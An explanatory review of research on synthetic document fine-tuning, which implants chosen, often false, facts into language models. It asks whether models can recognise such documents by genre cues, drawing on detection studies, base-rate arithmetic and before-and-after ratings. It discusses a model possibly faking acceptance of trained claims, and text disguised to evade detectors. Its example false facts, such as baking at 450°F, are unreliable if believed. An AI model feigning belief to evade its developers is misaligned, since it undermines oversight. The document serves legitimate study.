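# Whether language models can recognise synthetic training documents by genre cues

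## What counts as recognising a synthetic training document

Developers train a large language model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of documents, most of them web pages. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of that text for other people to read. Developers now also train models on synthetic documents, which another language model has generated to look like news articles, forum threads, research papers or stories. A naturally occurring document is one that somebody produced for a purpose other than training a model, such as informing readers or selling shoes, and that a developer later collected.

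People who generate synthetic training documents usually want a model to absorb the contents as it would any other text, so it matters to them whether the model can tell these documents from real ones. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises the worry that a sufficiently capable model might notice the imitation, and then ignore the documents' claims or merely act as though it accepted them. The model might notice through genre, because forum threads and news reports have habits of form and wording, and small mistakes in imitating them are evidence that a document is synthetic. Few researchers have tested this directly, and the nearest thing to a direct test fills a few pages of an appendix to the same paper. Most other evidence is indirect, so its interpretation depends heavily on what "recognise" means in each case.

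### How researchers make and use synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues study synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). Researchers take a model that has finished its ordinary training and train it further on thousands of synthetic documents that all presuppose one chosen claim, the implanted fact. They often choose a false claim because it makes the effect of training easy to see. If a model starts telling people to bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F, it almost certainly picked that up from the new documents. To test whether the model "believes" the claim, the researchers check whether it uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal representation of the claim resembles that of true statements.

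The documents start from what the researchers call a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim holds. One of their false claims is that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow Fibonacci ratios. Its universe context describes the discovery of this pattern by a Dr Elena Marconi in 2018, an Oxford institute's analysis of 14 million retail trades, a brain-imaging study at Stanford and a Swiss hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23%. This detail makes the claim easier to accept. A universe context can also settle in advance questions that the documents might otherwise answer differently, such as whether the year would have a different length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

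A generating model next turns the description into a large number of texts. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) give the counts for a recent case in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They invented a company whose models print a section sign whenever they classify their situation as an evaluation, in order to train a real model to do the same. They extracted 11 key facts from the universe context, then generated 75 document types for each fact and 40 document ideas for each type, which comes to 33,000 ideas. The generator, GPT-4.1, wrote up to ten documents for each idea. The finished corpus held 164,470 documents and about 90 million tokens, or roughly 550 tokens a document.

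Slocum and colleagues generate documents in much the same way, moving from document types such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks to ideas and then to full texts. They add a revision step in which a model criticises and rewrites each document. The unrevised drafts contradicted the universe context in places, supported the claim only vaguely, and sometimes contained unfilled placeholders in place of names. One round of revision strengthened the implanted belief, but a second round did not strengthen it further.

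Training then uses the same objective as ordinary pretraining. For a document made up of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and mₜ is 1 for tokens that count towards the loss and 0 for tokens that the researchers have masked. Nobody asks the model a question at this stage and it writes no answer. It predicts a token, and the procedure corrects the weights.

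Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 synthetic documents for each implanted fact, at about 500 tokens per document and 20 million tokens in total. This cost about $80 per fact with the small model they mostly used. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, on a mix of these and 40,000 documents from C4, a public collection of web text. They used 24 false facts, ranging from conceivable recent events to claims that flatly contradict basic science, and implanted one at a time in most experiments.

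Every synthetic document also began with the tag DOCTAG, which was masked in the loss. Both the web documents and the tag serve to limit salience, which is how readily a model brings up a trained topic when it isn't relevant. When most training documents open on the same subject, a general bias towards that subject helps the model predict them, but the bias carries over into unrelated conversations. The tag lets the model learn to expect the subject only after the tag. The masked tag is still in the model's input, though, and no web document has it. A model in this training run could therefore separate synthetic documents from web documents perfectly without any sensitivity to genre, so nothing it learns about the difference can safely count as evidence that it recognises genre cues.

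SDF began as a research tool, but developers now use documents like these to teach models about their own character. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains its Claude models on stories about well-behaved AIs and on generated documents about the company's constitution, the text that sets out how Claude should think and behave. Anthropic has applied these methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar stage between pretraining and training on example conversations. Both groups report better behaviour in safety tests. Unlike the documents of Slocum and colleagues, these are meant to teach the model something the developers believe is true.

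### Machine-written, fabricated, false, and written for training

Four properties of a document are easy to confuse. A machine may have written it. It may be fabricated, meaning that its stated source, author or events do not exist. Its claims may be false. Someone may have produced it to train a model. Most documents in the SDF experiments have all four properties, but each can occur without the others.

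A document can be machine-written, fabricated, false or written for training without having any of the other three properties. If a shop has a chatbot draft an accurate description of a real kettle, the text is machine-written, but it is neither fabricated nor false, and its purpose is to sell kettles. A student who writes up an experiment she never ran, and looks up the accepted value for her conclusion, has fabricated a document by hand, though its conclusion is true. Biology textbooks of the 1940s wrongly gave the number of human chromosomes as 48 instead of 46, but real authors wrote them in good faith for human readers. A contractor who writes a correct answer to a geography question for a chatbot's training set has produced training text by hand, with no invented source or error.

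The combinations in research are just as varied. In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true facts and 20 false ones with the same pipeline, so the two sets of documents were produced the same way and differ in whether the central claim is true. Kutasov and colleagues generate training documents by machine but try to avoid fabrication. They tell the generator not to include dates, authors' names, people with credentials, links, or facts about the world that aren't in the constitution, on the grounds that any such reference would be an obvious invention. Their corpus also includes openly fictional stories, which can hardly be called false.

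These distinctions limit what a detection test can show. Another false claim in *Believe It or Not* is that honeybees break the sound barrier in short bursts. A model that flags an article about such bees may be responding to the false physics, and it might flag a human hoaxer's article just as readily. If every synthetic document in a test is false and every natural one is broadly true, we can't tell from a high score which difference the model detected. A test of genre cues has to hold truth constant, for instance by comparing synthetic and natural articles about the same true events. It also has to account for web pages that a machine wrote for human readers. These count as naturally occurring because nobody made them to train a model, but a detector of machine prose will flag them.

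### Four senses of "recognise"

In the most easily tested sense, a model recognises a synthetic document if it correctly identifies it as synthetic when shown it and asked. The question may be a yes-or-no choice, a choice between two texts, or a rating of how machine-made a text looks, which is what Slocum and colleagues use. All of these measure the ability under favourable conditions, because the question prompts the model to look for signs of origin. In discussing whether models notice that they are being tested, Donnelly and colleagues point out that asking changes the input, and that an answer given in a separate interaction does not show what the model recognised in the original one. Both points also apply to training documents.

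A model may also encode the difference internally, whether or not it would give the right answer when asked. As it processes a text, it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers at each layer. Researchers can test whether these encode a distinction by training a probe on them. A probe is a simple classifier, commonly a weighted sum w·h + b of the activations h, with the weights w fitted on labelled examples and a cut-off between the two classes. Slocum and colleagues, for example, fitted probes to the activations at layer 35 of their 70-billion-parameter model, using 200 statements about entities such as companies and artists, labelled as true or false. A probe for synthetic origin would need documents labelled by origin, and even a successful one would show only that the activations contain the information, not that anything else in the model depends on it.

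In the sense most relevant to the worry about SDF, a model recognises synthetic documents if it uses their difference from natural ones during training. There is some reason to expect a limited version of this. A model that has inferred from the opening lines that a text is machine-made may predict the remaining tokens better, so the training objective rewards some sensitivity to origin. This does not establish that the claims in a document the model identifies as synthetic alter its later behaviour less than the same claims in a natural one. Only a training experiment that varies how recognisable the documents are and measures what the model learns from them can show that. After one such experiment, in which models identified warning labels when asked but still absorbed most of the claims beneath them, Slocum and colleagues left open whether the models did not use this ability during training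 or used it and internalised the claims anyway.

Finally, a model may recall after training that certain documents were synthetic, even when they are no longer in its context. Researchers test for this by telling a model that it has recently been fine-tuned and asking what the new information was. Correct answers are hard to interpret because a model tends to bring up a salient topic in response to any vague question. It can therefore name the implanted subject without remembering anything about the origin or quality of the documents.

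A model may recognise synthetic documents in one of these senses but not another. It could identify them accurately when asked but not use that ability in training, or it could discount them in training but be unable to report this afterwards. Results from questioning models are the most common, but a developer would need results about use in training to judge whether the method is at risk.

### Genre, register and genre cues

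A genre is a kind of document with a recognised purpose and form, such as a forum thread, news report, research paper or podcast transcript. Register is the vocabulary and grammar typical of a situation of use. Register is easier to measure than genre, because one can count features such as contractions, first-person pronouns or passive verbs per thousand words and compare their frequencies between collections. Two documents can belong to the same genre but differ in register, such as a tabloid report and a financial newspaper's report of the same strike.

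A genre cue is a feature of form or register that fits the claimed genre badly and so suggests imitation. The crudest example is an unfilled placeholder in a supposedly published news story. Kutasov and colleagues list subtler ones in their guidance for improving another kind of synthetic text, simulated users' messages to a chatbot. The generated users opened with "Hi there", introduced themselves by name, explained far more background than a real person would, and wrote in tidy paragraphs. All of these features might well appear in a first email to a stranger, but they count as cues here because people seldom write that way in a chat window.

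Genre cues are separate from content cues, such as an impossible claim or a nonexistent institute, and from general signs of machine authorship, such as a phrase that a model often uses in every genre. A model that identifies a synthetic forum post might rely on any of the three, and a single accuracy score does not show which.

### Hit rates, false alarms and base rates

Two numbers describe any yes-or-no detector, human or machine. The hit rate is the share of synthetic documents it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of naturally occurring documents it flags. Neither means much without the other, since a detector that flags everything has a hit rate of 100%.

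Many detectors, including probes and models that give ratings, produce a graded score, so the two rates depend on the cut-off. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic document scores higher than a randomly chosen natural one, with ties counting half. For example, suppose three synthetic documents score 9, 7 and 4 and three natural ones score 6, 3 and 2. The synthetic document scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 4 against 6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

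AUROC and the two rates leave out how common synthetic documents are, and that frequency, the base rate, can matter more than the quality of the detector. Take an invented but reasonable case in which 1% of a collection is synthetic and a detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 10,000 documents the outcome would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
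| Synthetic | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Naturally occurring | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All documents | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged documents, about 15%, are synthetic. At this base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.9% for most flags to be correct. In a mixture like that of Slocum and colleagues, where half the documents are synthetic, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A model might therefore have good grounds for suspicion during concentrated fine-tuning, but very weak grounds when a developer scatters the same documents thinly through pretraining.

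Even when synthetic documents are rare, cues too weak to identify a single one could in principle identify a whole set of them. By Bayes' rule, the odds that documents are synthetic after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the documents are synthetic. Let the starting odds again be 1 to 99, and suppose that a reader has ten documents that are either all synthetic or all natural. In each, the reader observes features that are twice as likely in a synthetic document as in a natural one. One document raises the odds only to 2 to 99. If the evidence from each document is independent, all ten together multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which raises them to 1,024 to 99, or about 10 to 1 in favour of synthetic origin.

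The calculation requires the reader to know that the documents share an origin, and it requires each document to provide independent evidence. Both conditions are hard to meet. A shared unusual claim might suggest a common origin but does not prove it, since people also repeat one another. Independence is doubtful because one generator writes all the documents from one universe context under closely related prompts, so a habit that shows in the first is likely to show in the rest. Kutasov and colleagues forbid their generator from using seven names, including Chen and Sarah, to avoid repetition. One of these names appears in the Fibonacci universe context, which includes a Stanford neuroscientist called Dr James Chen. If the same habit puts the same telltale name in ten documents, the last nine add little to the first, and in the extreme case the odds stay at 2 to 99.

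Natural documents also repeat one another, as when ten newspapers print the same agency report, so repetition alone does not show that documents are synthetic. But a textbook, a forum thread and a podcast transcript that share an odd turn of phrase can look synthetic as a set, even if each would look unremarkable alone, because separate human authors would rarely all use that phrase. Multiplying the evidence from each document as if the documents were independent can therefore overstate or understate its combined strength. Finding out which would require comparing whole sets of synthetic documents with whole sets of natural ones.

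## How well language models identify machine-written text

In most detection studies, a model reads one text and judges whether a person or a machine wrote it. This question is broader than whether someone made the text to train a model, but it is the best-measured part of the subject. A model that can't tell machine prose from human prose has little chance of spotting a synthetic training document by its style.

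### Asking a model who wrote a text

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. Each model received one document at a time and one prompt, with no labelled examples, web access or other tools. All 72 judged a sample of 860 documents, and ten also judged a collection of 36,427 essays, news articles, stories, peer reviews, web pages and other texts. The prompt asked separately who had supplied the ideas and who had written the prose. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon correctly identified who had written the prose 94–95% of the time in the full collection, and they did worst on human drafts that a model had reworded. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the texts written entirely by a machine and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts.

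Language models have only recently become able to identify machine-written text. On the 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, got 55% of the prose judgements right, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2, from 2025, got 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 got 94%. Open-weight models lag behind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 71% and wrongly flagged about 14% of the documents written entirely by humans.

Many of the benchmark texts were public before the newest models finished training, so the models might have seen them with their labels. Desai and colleagues therefore added 200 stories from after the models' training cut-offs, on which accuracy fell by at most 3.4%. They also tested the models on 1,000 news articles published after all the models were released. The strongest models classed as machine-written between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram, a commercial detector, classed as human. Nobody knows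 for certain who wrote those articles, so the models may be right about some of them. One of the study's authors works for Pangram's maker.

The researchers also measured the rate of one false alarm in 9,687 on unusually clean text, after removing non-English text, machine-translated web spam, and old web pages with machine-written summaries attached. A developer's web data contains plenty of this material, so a model reading it would probably raise false alarms more often.

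Older models are still relevant here because researchers ran the main SDF experiments on one, Llama 3.3 70B. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) included it among 15 models tested as both writers and detectors. Each model wrote 1,000 texts, mostly of 150 to 300 words, on topics matching those of 1,000 human texts. Every model then labelled all 16,000 texts as human-written or machine-written. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 99.2% of the time on average, GPT-5.5 98.8%, GPT-4o 71.8% and Llama 3.3 64.1%.

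The balance between missed machine texts and wrongly flagged human texts changed from one generation of detectors to the next. The two oldest detectors missed more than 80% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 13% of human ones. The five from 2024 and 2025 missed 40–48% of machine texts, depending on the generation of the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged 36.5% of human texts. The eight from 2026 missed 6–13% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 3.6% of human ones.

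Llama 3.3 leaned heavily towards "machine". Yuan and colleagues report its accuracy and its F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are correct. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f give

accuracy = (h + 1 − f) / 2 and F1 = 2h / (1 + h + f).

On its own texts, Llama 3.3 had an accuracy of 0.708 and an F1 of 0.768, which imply that it flagged about 97% of them and wrongly flagged about 55% of human texts. On texts by Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 0.538 and 0.577, which imply that it flagged only about 63% of the machine texts, while its false-positive rate stayed near 55%. Averaged over all writers, it flagged about 83% of machine texts, so it was only about 1.5 times as likely to flag a machine text as a human one. If half the documents in a training mixture were synthetic and Llama 3.3 judged them as it judged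 these texts, about 60% of its flags would be correct, which is hardly better than the 50% it would get by flagging everything.

A poor score of this kind can come from a tendency to give the same answer. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, found that Llama 2 13B answered "no" almost regardless of the text when they asked whether a machine had written it. They then reversed the question, asking whether a human had written the text, and corrected for the model's average preference between the two answers. The same model's AUROC rose from between 0.36 and 0.71 to 0.81, so the first set-up had understated its ability to tell machine-written text from human-written text. Something similar may be true of Llama 3.3.

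For the newest models, machine authorship is becoming a poor sign that a text was made for training. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that machines wrote 31.1% of the tokens in quality-filtered web text from August 2026. If the share of documents is similar, a perfect detector of machine prose run on 10,000 documents, again including 100 synthetic training documents, would flag all 100 along with about 3,080 ordinary web pages. Only 3% of its flags would be training documents. The same detector would do far better on web text from before 2022, so measurements of how recognisable synthetic documents are depend heavily on the age of the natural documents used for comparison.

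### What trained detectors and experienced readers can find

Text may contain more evidence of machine authorship than a prompted model uses, and classifiers trained on labelled examples give some idea of how much more. Baidya and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. They paired answers of similar length because ChatGPT's tend to be longer, and a classifier could otherwise tell them apart by length alone. RoBERTa reached an AUROC of 0.9994 on new answers from the same collection. GPT-4o-mini, which they only prompted, reached 0.85 on a sample of 200.

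Trained detectors lose much of this advantage when the material changes. In the same experiments, AUROC fell by 5 to 30 points when the researchers trained a detector on one collection and tested it on another with a different machine writer. DeBERTa, another small model, still ranked the texts in the new collection fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but its accuracy was 57% because the threshold it had learned no longer fell between the human and machine texts. Commercial detectors trained on much wider material handle such changes better. In the comparison by Desai and colleagues, Pangram was right 98% of the time and the best prompted models 98–99%, excluding reworded human drafts, which Pangram labels by a different rule. On ordinary unedited text, the best prompted models now match trained detectors.

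Human readers' accuracy at identifying machine-written text varies widely between studies. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites several studies that found accuracy of 50–55%, and one in which readers recognised 67% of human texts but as little as 32% of machine texts. The 19 annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) averaged 87.6% across 16 datasets in nine languages. Experience with language models probably explains much of the difference. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave the same 60 articles to two groups of freelancers. Four who seldom or never wrote with language models flagged 56.7% of the machine articles and 51.7% of the human ones, which is close to chance, though they were confident in their answers. Five who often wrote with such models flagged 92.7% of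 the machine articles and 4.0% of the human ones. None of them had any training for the task.

So the evidence was in the texts, but inexperienced readers didn't know what to look for. Language models may have improved for a similar reason. Desai and colleagues suggest that models now see far more machine-written text because the web they train on is full of it, though nobody has tested this by varying the training data. General improvement would also explain the trend, since detection accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on a general index of capabilities across the 61 models that had one.

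### Documents that somebody has edited or disguised

Few of these texts resemble a document that someone has worked on to make it look real. The makers of SDF documents ask for particular genres and often have a model revise the drafts, as Slocum and colleagues did. The articles in the freelancers' later rounds are closer to such documents. Russell and colleagues had the experienced readers judge 300 articles in five sets of 60, half of them machine-written, and made the machine-written articles harder to identify with each set. In one set, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles. For the last set, the researchers paid the readers to list the signs they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time, to write articles that would get past a detector using the guidebook. The hit rates below are percentages of the 30 machine-written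 articles in each set.

| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experienced readers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Pangram | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90.0 |
| GPTZero, another commercial detector | 100 | 96.7 | 100 | 76.7 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 100 | 93.3 | 100 | 56.7 | 6.7 |
| o1, prompted | 93.3 | 66.6 | 96.7 | 40.0 | 20.0 |

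Paraphrasing did not affect GPT-4o's performance as a detector. Its hit rate fell from 100% to 6.7% on disguised articles by a stronger model, o1-pro, but almost half of that fall had already occurred when o1-pro wrote without any disguise. Pangram and the majority of readers still caught nearly all of the disguised articles, so the instructions had removed only the evidence that the prompted models were using. With the guidebook, GPT-4o caught 80% of the undisguised o1-pro articles but only 3.3% of the disguised ones. One of the five readers took contractions and slang as proof of a human author and caught none of the disguised articles.

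The 6.7% can't be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026. GPT-4o scored 55% on the newer test, where Fable 5.2 scored 94%, and nobody has yet published the same disguise experiment with a model that strong. Pangram's 90% suggests that a good enough detector would catch most such articles, but that result comes from only 30 articles written from one prompt. A developer who can generate thousands of documents can also try many prompts and keep the documents that go undetected.

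Most other tests of edited text have a model change a human original. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) does this in six steps. Claude Haiku, a small and cheap model, correctly labelled 96.4% of untouched reports but only 41.1% after the final step. Its accuracy on news fell from 91.9% to 46.2%. Its accuracy rose from 53.2% to 66.8% on research abstracts, where it had mistaken many of the untouched ones for machine writing. In the 860-document sample of Desai and colleagues, even the best models recognised only about 80% of the human drafts that a machine had reworded. Part of that shortfall comes from how the benchmarks define machine prose, which includes drafts where the model changed only 2% of the words.

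SDF documents go in the opposite direction, since they are machine text written to resemble human writing. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) covers a closer case, in which language models tried to imitate the writing of ordinary people, including senders of office emails. GPTZero classified fewer than 55% of the imitations as human in every setting, and often fewer than 20%. It almost never classified GPT-4o's imitations as human, possibly because its makers had tuned it to catch OpenAI's models.

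A fabricated date probably does little to hide a synthetic document from the strongest models. Opus 5.5 sometimes gives an old date as a reason for calling a text human, since nobody had a capable chatbot in 2018. On the machine-reworded drafts where it did so, its accuracy was 35.4%, against 80.3% on such drafts overall. This does not prove that the date caused the errors, because a model already inclined to answer "human" may simply mention the date in support. Desai and colleagues tested the effect by changing every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on either prose or ideas, no more than when they answered the same prompt twice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its verdicts on ideas.

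A feature that a detector names in its explanation may not have decided its answer. Yuan and colleagues found that Mixtral, one of the two oldest models in their study, mentioned coherence in 83.3% of its explanations when it correctly identified machine-written text and in 85.6% when it mistook such text for human writing.

### Whether models know their own output

A model might recognise synthetic documents especially well if it had written them itself. Early studies disagreed about whether models can recognise their own text. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to do so, while Davidson and colleagues found that models just chose the answer they thought best. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models each judged whether they had written texts produced by the group. Most scored below the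 90% they would have reached by always answering "not mine".

Newer work explains some of the disagreement. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested 13 to 21 models in various formats and found that accuracy depended heavily on how the text was presented and what kind of task had produced it. They also confirmed that models tend to identify text they consider well written as their own. In the 15-model comparison by Yuan and colleagues, four models detected their own texts significantly better than texts by other models of their generation, three significantly worse, and the rest showed no clear difference. Llama 3.3 was one of the four, with an advantage of three percentage points.

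The strongest models can now identify which company's model wrote a text. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it never named the exact model when that model was released in 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon identified the company about equally well, so the ability seems to come from knowing each company's style rather than from a model's familiarity with its own writing. A model could therefore learn to spot documents from a common generator even if it did not write them.

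### How a classifier can tell collections apart without noticing who wrote them

Detection studies normally match the human and machine texts in topic and length, but the texts in an SDF training set are much less closely matched. A classifier could therefore separate the synthetic documents from the C4 pages by features unrelated to machine authorship. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024; NeurIPS 2025) shows how easily this can happen. Neural networks trained to identify which public web dataset a single passage came from did so with surprisingly high accuracy, while people did poorly at the same task.

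*Measuring Fingerprints* examined C4 and five other collections, all drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The collections differed mainly in how their makers had filtered and processed the pages. These small differences left traces, which the study calls fingerprints, in formatting, vocabulary and the distribution of subjects. The fingerprints survived when a model rephrased the text, so formatting was not their only source. They also carried over into new text generated by models trained on these collections, and a classifier trained only on the original text could tell which collection the model had been trained on.

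A classifier that scores well at telling SDF documents from C4 pages may only have learned to recognise C4. Researchers could check by testing it on natural documents from another collection. If it labelled those synthetic, it would have learned what C4 looks like but little about synthetic text.

A difference in the mix of genres can produce the same illusion. Suppose that one collection is 70% forum threads and 30% news reports, and another is the reverse. Suppose also that, within each genre, documents from the two collections are indistinguishable. A classifier that assigns every thread to the first collection and every report to the second will be right 70% of the time without detecting any flaw in the imitation. SDF generators work from long lists of document types, and nobody chooses those lists to match the mix on the web. A test of genre cues therefore has to compare documents of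 the same genre, such as synthetic forum threads with real ones.

### How predictability passes for familiarity

Machine text is easier for a language model to predict than human text. Measuring this difference needs no trained classifier, because a language model computes the probability of each token as it processes text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 26 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 26 equally likely tokens each time. Baidya and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, to measure the perplexity of answers written by people and by ChatGPT. The median was 26.4 for the human answers and 6.4 for ChatGPT's, which correspond to average losses per token of about 3.27 and 1.85.

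The smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, separated human-written from machine-written text with an AUROC of 0.91 using perplexity alone. TinyLlama, which is nearly ten times larger, scored 0.57 when researchers asked it who had written each text. A small model's predictions can therefore contain information about authorship even when such a model can't use it to answer a question. Because these results come from different models, they don't prove that TinyLlama's own predictions would have worked as well, but a language model trained on similar text would probably assign low perplexity to the same passages.

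Researchers also use low loss as a sign that a model has seen a text before. Tests that try to infer whether a text was in the training set are called membership inference attacks. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) found in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* that such tests often mistake machine-written text for training data.

1. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a token that it considers probable, so its text contains few surprises for that model.
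2. Other language models have learned from similar text and make similar predictions. They also assign the text a low loss, even if they have never seen it.
3. Training on any text, human or machine, lowers the model's loss on that text.
4. A membership test observes the low loss without knowing which of the two causes produced it. If it assumes training, it will count predictable new text as old.

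Suppose, for illustration, that a human text has an average loss of 3.3 before a model trains on it and 3.1 afterwards. A tester who counts any text with a loss below 3.2 as training data will sort human texts correctly. But a machine-written text the model has never seen might have a loss of 1.9, far below the threshold, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the model trained on it.

The experiment used GPT-Neo 2.7B, a model whose training data are public. Naseh and Mireshghallah first compared human texts from its training set with human texts from outside it. On Wikipedia articles, the simplest test, which uses the loss directly, had an AUROC of 0.66. They then replaced each outside text with a machine version generated from its first 30 tokens. With Llama 3.1 as the generator, the AUROC fell to 0.20, which means that GPT-Neo had a lower loss on the unseen machine text than on the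 real training text in about 80% of pairs. The AUROC was 0.24 with GPT-Neo's own continuations, so the effect doesn't depend on the model having generated the text itself.

The result is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. On research papers, the loss test scored 0.69 against text by Llama 2 and 0.61 against text by GPT-3.5, so it did not prefer the machine text there. The paper describes another test, which divides the loss by the compressed size of the text, as more robust, and its score never fell below 0.65. But on Wikipedia this test scored 0.96 against text by Llama 2 and only 0.62 against human texts from outside the training set. Neither group was in the training data, so a test of membership alone should have scored about the same on both. It seems to have been detecting machine text too, but rating it less likely to be training data rather than more.

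For SDF, this means that a low loss on a synthetic document after fine-tuning is no evidence that the model has memorised it, because the loss may have been low before training. Measuring the loss before and after training would account for this, but training on 40,000 documents about one invented discovery will also lower the loss on other documents about it, including ones the model was not trained on. The researchers would need to hold back some documents from the same generator and check whether the loss fell further on the ones used in training.

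## Ratings of training documents before and after fine-tuning on them

Researchers can also compare a model's judgements, rather than its losses, before and after training. Slocum and colleagues did this with SDF documents, which is probably the most direct test so far of whether a model recognises the synthetic documents it trains on. They asked fine-tuned models how model-generated the documents in their own training sets looked, and asked the original model the same question. The original model rated most of the documents as highly synthetic. The fine-tuned models rated them as more realistic, and in some cases as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

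The rating test was a minor part of a paper about belief, and Slocum and colleagues leave it out of their online summary. They print the prompts they used to judge beliefs but not the one for the ratings. Their written account gives the direction of each result but no average ratings, so we don't know how far the ratings moved.

### What the models rated

The original model was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and each fine-tuned model was a copy trained with SDF on one implanted fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, wrote the documents in most of the paper's experiments. The models rated a sample of 40 documents, presumably 40 for each fact, since 40 split among two dozen facts would be fewer than two each. All the sampled documents came from the training set, so the fine-tuned models never rated a synthetic document that was new to them.

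The two other reference points are a sample of C4, which represents naturally occurring text, and a set of synthetic documents that open with a warning about their own origin. For the synthetic set, the chart's caption cites "Section X", a placeholder that was never filled in. It appears to refer to the documents from another of the paper's experiments, which begin "This is a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data".

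### How the original model rated the documents

For most facts, the original Llama rated the documents as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents with a warning. At face value, these ratings suggest that a document's contents and wording led the model to rate it as synthetic almost as strongly as an outright statement did.

The ratings may also have bunched at the top of the scale. If the model gave an 8 or 9 out of 10 to anything that seemed slightly artificial, a document with two or three weak cues would score almost as high as one that included an explicit statement of its origin. We could learn little about the strength of the cues from the small gap between those scores.

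Llama 3.3 wrongly flagged more than half of the human texts in tests by Yuan and colleagues, which makes this a real concern. A high rating from such a judge means little without its ratings of natural text for comparison. Slocum and colleagues included C4 pages in the experiment, but in their text they compare these only with the ratings from the fine-tuned models.

### How the fine-tuned models rated them

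After fine-tuning, the models rated the documents about their own implanted fact as more realistic than the original Llama had. For some of the more plausible facts, they also rated the documents as more realistic than text from C4. Slocum and colleagues give two examples. One is that in August 2022 Kansas voters approved a constitutional amendment removing abortion protections, by 52% to 48%. In reality, about 59% voted against it. The other is that a committee advising the US drug regulator voted 12–0 to recommend Relyvrio, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS. The real drug won approval amid controversy, and its maker later withdrew it.

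Fine-tuning reversed the order of the ratings, whereas a model that had lost the ability to tell synthetic documents from web pages should rate the two sets about equally. Suppose that the original model rates three synthetic documents 9, 8 and 7, where higher means more synthetic, and three web pages 4, 3 and 2. Its AUROC is 1. If the fine-tuned model rates the same synthetic documents 3, 2 and 1 and the web pages as before, the synthetic document scores higher in only one of the nine pairs and ties in two, for an AUROC of 2/9, or about 0.22. This is far below chance, so the fine-tuned model still separates the two groups fairly well, but in the wrong order. A model's ratings can therefore change while it retains information about which documents are synthetic, and Slocum and colleagues did find traces of synthetic origin when they applied probes to a smaller fine-tuned model.

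C4 is also an easy standard to beat. Many of its pages are sales copy, lists or fragments of larger pages, and a model that often mistakes human writing for machine writing may well rate these as suspicious. The researchers also did not match the two sets by genre. An invented news report about a referendum resembles real news reports, so it might look more natural than a genuine page of product descriptions, whether or not the model believes what the report says about Kansas.

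### Revision did little to make the documents look natural

Slocum and colleagues revised the documents partly to remove placeholders and other obvious signs of machine authorship. After successive rounds of revision, they had the documents rated by the original Llama, the fine-tuned models and Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger Anthropic model from 2025. The original Llama's ratings barely changed. The fine-tuned models rated the revised documents as slightly more realistic, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as more likely to be synthetic.

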